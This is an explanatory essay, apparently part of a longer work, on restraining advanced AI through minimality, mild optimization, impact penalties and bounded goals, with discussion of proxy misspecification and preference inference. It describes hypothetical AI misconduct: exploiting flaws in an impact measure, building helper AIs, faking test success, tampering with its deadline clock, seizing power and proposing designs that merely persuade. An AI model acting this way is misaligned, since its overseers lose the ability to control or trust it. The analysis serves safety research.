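On Arbital, Yudkowsky treats restraint as a way to do one crucial job without first building a friendly AI. Arbital's *Minimality principle* assumes that others that could destroy the world will soon follow the first sufficiently advanced AI. The first one should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing this, which Arbital calls a pivotal act.

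According to Arbital's minimality principle, the least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if its physical steps look riskier. It may be dangerous, for example, for an AI to search every field of knowledge for ways to achieve a goal. Designers could limit routine searches to one field and require the AI to get permission for wider ones. Houshalter's penalty on computation treats a million operations used to sort a list the same as a million used to work out how to deceive someone. The minimality principle is closer to what designers want, but somebody has to recognise which kinds of thinking are dangerous.

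Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why the builder should combine several restraints. An AI that has to paint one car pink with as little impact as possible may keep trying to reduce its impact at the twentieth decimal place, which could expose a small flaw in the impact measure. An AI that doesn't try as hard is less likely to find the flaw. But without an impact penalty, even a plan that takes little effort might fill galaxies with pink cars. An AI with a small task, an impact penalty and limited effort seems much more likely to paint the car and stop.

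The unsolved problem is again how to stop the AI from building a helper. Arbital compares a mild optimiser to an intelligent person who eventually gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AI ruin* doubts that anyone could safely perform a pivotal act with an AI that doesn't value human survival for its own sake, because there is no obvious way to keep a system that capable from using dangerous strategies. A pivotal act also fits the table's criteria badly, because it needs a great deal of search and it is hard to check that nobody anywhere will build a dangerous AI.

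Paul Christiano raised a more practical difficulty in the comments on Arbital's page about task-directed AIs, or "genies". People have to choose every goal for a genie, and to choose well they may need advice from other genies, which people must also direct. He thought the human effort could grow exponentially. He preferred an AI that mostly predicts what people would tell it to do and only occasionally asks them. He argued that its prediction errors would usually be harmless, because an AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of people to predict that they won't order their own deaths.

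Yudkowsky replied that a cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects on society. He thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be much harder to build than this kind of genie.

### The test is another proxy

Houshalter's AI learns what its designers want only from the pass-or-fail test. A comment on Arbital's list of open problems describes a robot that had to put a block into a slot. Researchers had trained it to recognise success through its cameras. The robot held the block where it appeared to be in the slot, although the block was far away from it. The researchers apparently fixed this by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints, but only because they had noticed the mistake.

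Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a proxy leaves out some of the things people value. In their example, the true value of a website is the sum of its advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community, but the AI's proxy includes only the first two. To represent limited resources, they require the squares of the four quantities to add up to no more than 100.

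Here is how this could go from an invented starting point:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A success threshold of 10 would stop the AI at the best point, while a threshold of 14 would cancel the whole improvement. As in the chatbot experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score does not show where to stop.

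Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough pushes people's welfare below any given level, provided the quantities the proxy omits can fall far enough. The theorem doesn't apply to an AI that stops early, and giving the AI a series of small tasks lets people correct the proxy between them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also recommend updating the proxy over time. But someone still has to notice what is missing, and Marklund and colleagues argue that specifying a complete objective may take more information than anyone can supply.

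### Simplicity does not recover human values

Another way to find the missing values would be to have an AI watch what people do and look for the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), show why this doesn't work. An explanation needs a reward R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. Together they have to produce the person's actual behaviour, π:

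**p(R) = π**

Take a woman who loses a game of chess. The natural explanation is that she wanted to win and made mistakes, but these also fit every move:

- She wanted nothing and played those moves out of fixed habit.
- She wanted to play exactly those moves and did what she wanted.
- She wanted to avoid exactly those moves and did the opposite of what she wanted.
- She wanted to lose, but chose her moves as if she wanted to win, with the same mistakes.

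Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward produces the behaviour, and this takes only a short instruction, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first three explanations on the list need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions, which makes them among the simplest possible. Mindermann and Armstrong call them degenerate because they reveal nothing about what she values.

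The natural explanation has to separate her wishes from her mistakes, so they expect it to be more complex. The last explanation on the list only reverses the reward and has the planner reverse it back, so it is about as simple as the natural one, but an AI that chose it would help her to lose.

The proof assumes that the AI already knows exactly how the person would act in every situation, so more observation wouldn't help. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make the natural explanation the shortest. The argument that the natural explanation is more complex is less formal than the rest.

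To get any further, the AI needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake. They think people must share many of these, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Language models may get some of these assumptions from text in which people explain what they want and criticise each other's choices. But treating those explanations as sincere is itself an assumption, and a model that can describe human values won't necessarily act on them.

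The result means that a preference for simplicity can't supply the values that the test leaves out. It is about explanations of behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a penalty on plan length makes plans safer.

### Would developers accept a weaker AI?

A reader of *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* doubted that a company able to build an extremely powerful AI would settle for a less powerful one. Someone answered that only AI built by groups that care about the risk was worth considering, because nobody could control a powerful company. The reader replied that there are many ways to influence a company, and asked whether a large company or an army wasn't most likely to build such an AI first.

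Developers have reasons to accept some restraints, including lawsuits, regulation and fear of accidents. Their willingness probably depends on how much usefulness a restraint removes. A limit on the number of paperclips hardly matters to a customer who has already decided how many to buy. A penalty that prevents long-term planning makes the product much less useful, and a rival who removes it can offer a better one. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on restraints that prevent valuable work.

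Restraint also doesn't make the people in charge trustworthy. Arbital warns that users face temptation for as long as they have a genie, whereas with a Sovereign people face it mainly while building it. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more hopeful about restraint. It argues that an AI with the same goals as its operators could help them concentrate power, and that it would be better to aim for an AI without scope-sensitive goals (roughly, goals for which more is always better). This would remove the AI's own reason to seek power, but an ambitious user could still seek power by giving it one limited task after another.

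### Small impacts add up

In the paperclip example, the honest order has an impact of 1, and the most dangerous plan, which uses an unrestricted AI, has an impact of 1,000. If impacts add up, 1,000 AIs that each place an honest order would together change the world as much as that plan, although none of them exceeded its limit. Real impacts may add up more slowly or faster, as when 1,000 extra lorries block a road that one would not affect.

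Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the other AIs exist and to what they produce. This could stop the AIs from deliberately combining their actions. It is less convincing as a safeguard against impacts that accumulate by accident, because Alice and Bob are indifferent to each other in this way, and their two small impacts still add up to a very large one.

A penalty on the total impact of all AIs would be more direct, but someone would have to track every AI and divide the allowed impact among competing developers. Armstrong and Levinstein call their own answer a patch. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of more reasons it is unsafe, and that this doesn't prove it is safe.

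### The optimistic case for bounded goals

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues that this kind of patching can still make a goal safe enough. Critics often show that an AI could satisfy some goal by killing everyone, then find a new loophole each time somebody adds a constraint. The contributor replies that if each new loophole is much harder to exploit than the last, the designers are debugging the goal, and the chance of a takeover may fall to almost nothing.

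The contributor's example is to make at most a million paperclips within a year for under $10,000, without causing any deaths or shortening the lives of any group by more than ten years. The constraints support one another. The deadline stops the AI from spending decades secretly gaining power, and the ban on causing deaths stops it from releasing machines that keep copying themselves after the deadline, because they would eventually kill someone. Capping the number of paperclips also greatly reduces what the AI could gain by taking over. The constraints only have to make a takeover less attractive than using the factory, even if a takeover remains possible.

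One critic replied that the constraints aren't independent, because the same people thought of them all. If two walls each have a 50% chance of falling, the chance that both fall is 25% if they are independent, but still 50% if whatever breaks one also breaks the other. The contributor answered that some limits work against almost any strategy. For example, no army could conquer medieval France in one second. This is a strong reply for very short deadlines, but another critic pointed out that such limits also rule out the large, long-term tasks that make powerful AI valuable.

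The contributor concedes that someone still has to get the goal into the AI, and that the AI might tamper with the clock that measures its deadline. The rule against deaths is also hard to write. One suggested version forbids only actions that are more than 90% likely to kill someone, so it would allow an action that is 80% likely to do so.

Bounded goals are an answer to the claim that any imperfect goal leads a powerful AI to take over the world, but they do much less to prevent ordinary harm. For example, an AI could charge 101 boxes of paperclips to a stranger's account while staying within limits of $10,000, one year and no deaths.

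### Could a modest AI help design a friendly one?

Houshalter hoped that AIs at or slightly above human level might help solve the friendly AI problem if people asked them for ideas. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* suggested that the penalty on computation might keep them at that level.

There is no pass-or-fail test for a friendly AI design. If the test is whether researchers find a design convincing, an AI that tries to pass with as little computation as possible will look for the design that is easiest to believe. Researchers could treat its proposals as suggestions and examine them as they would a colleague's, but they would still need to be able to recognise a good design.

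Smaller parts of the problem suit a restrained AI better. Researchers could ask it for a plan that defeats a proposed impact penalty in a particular gridworld, then run the plan to see whether it works. They could also ask for a proof that the penalty holds in a mathematical model and check the proof with ordinary software, but people would have to judge whether the model resembles the world.
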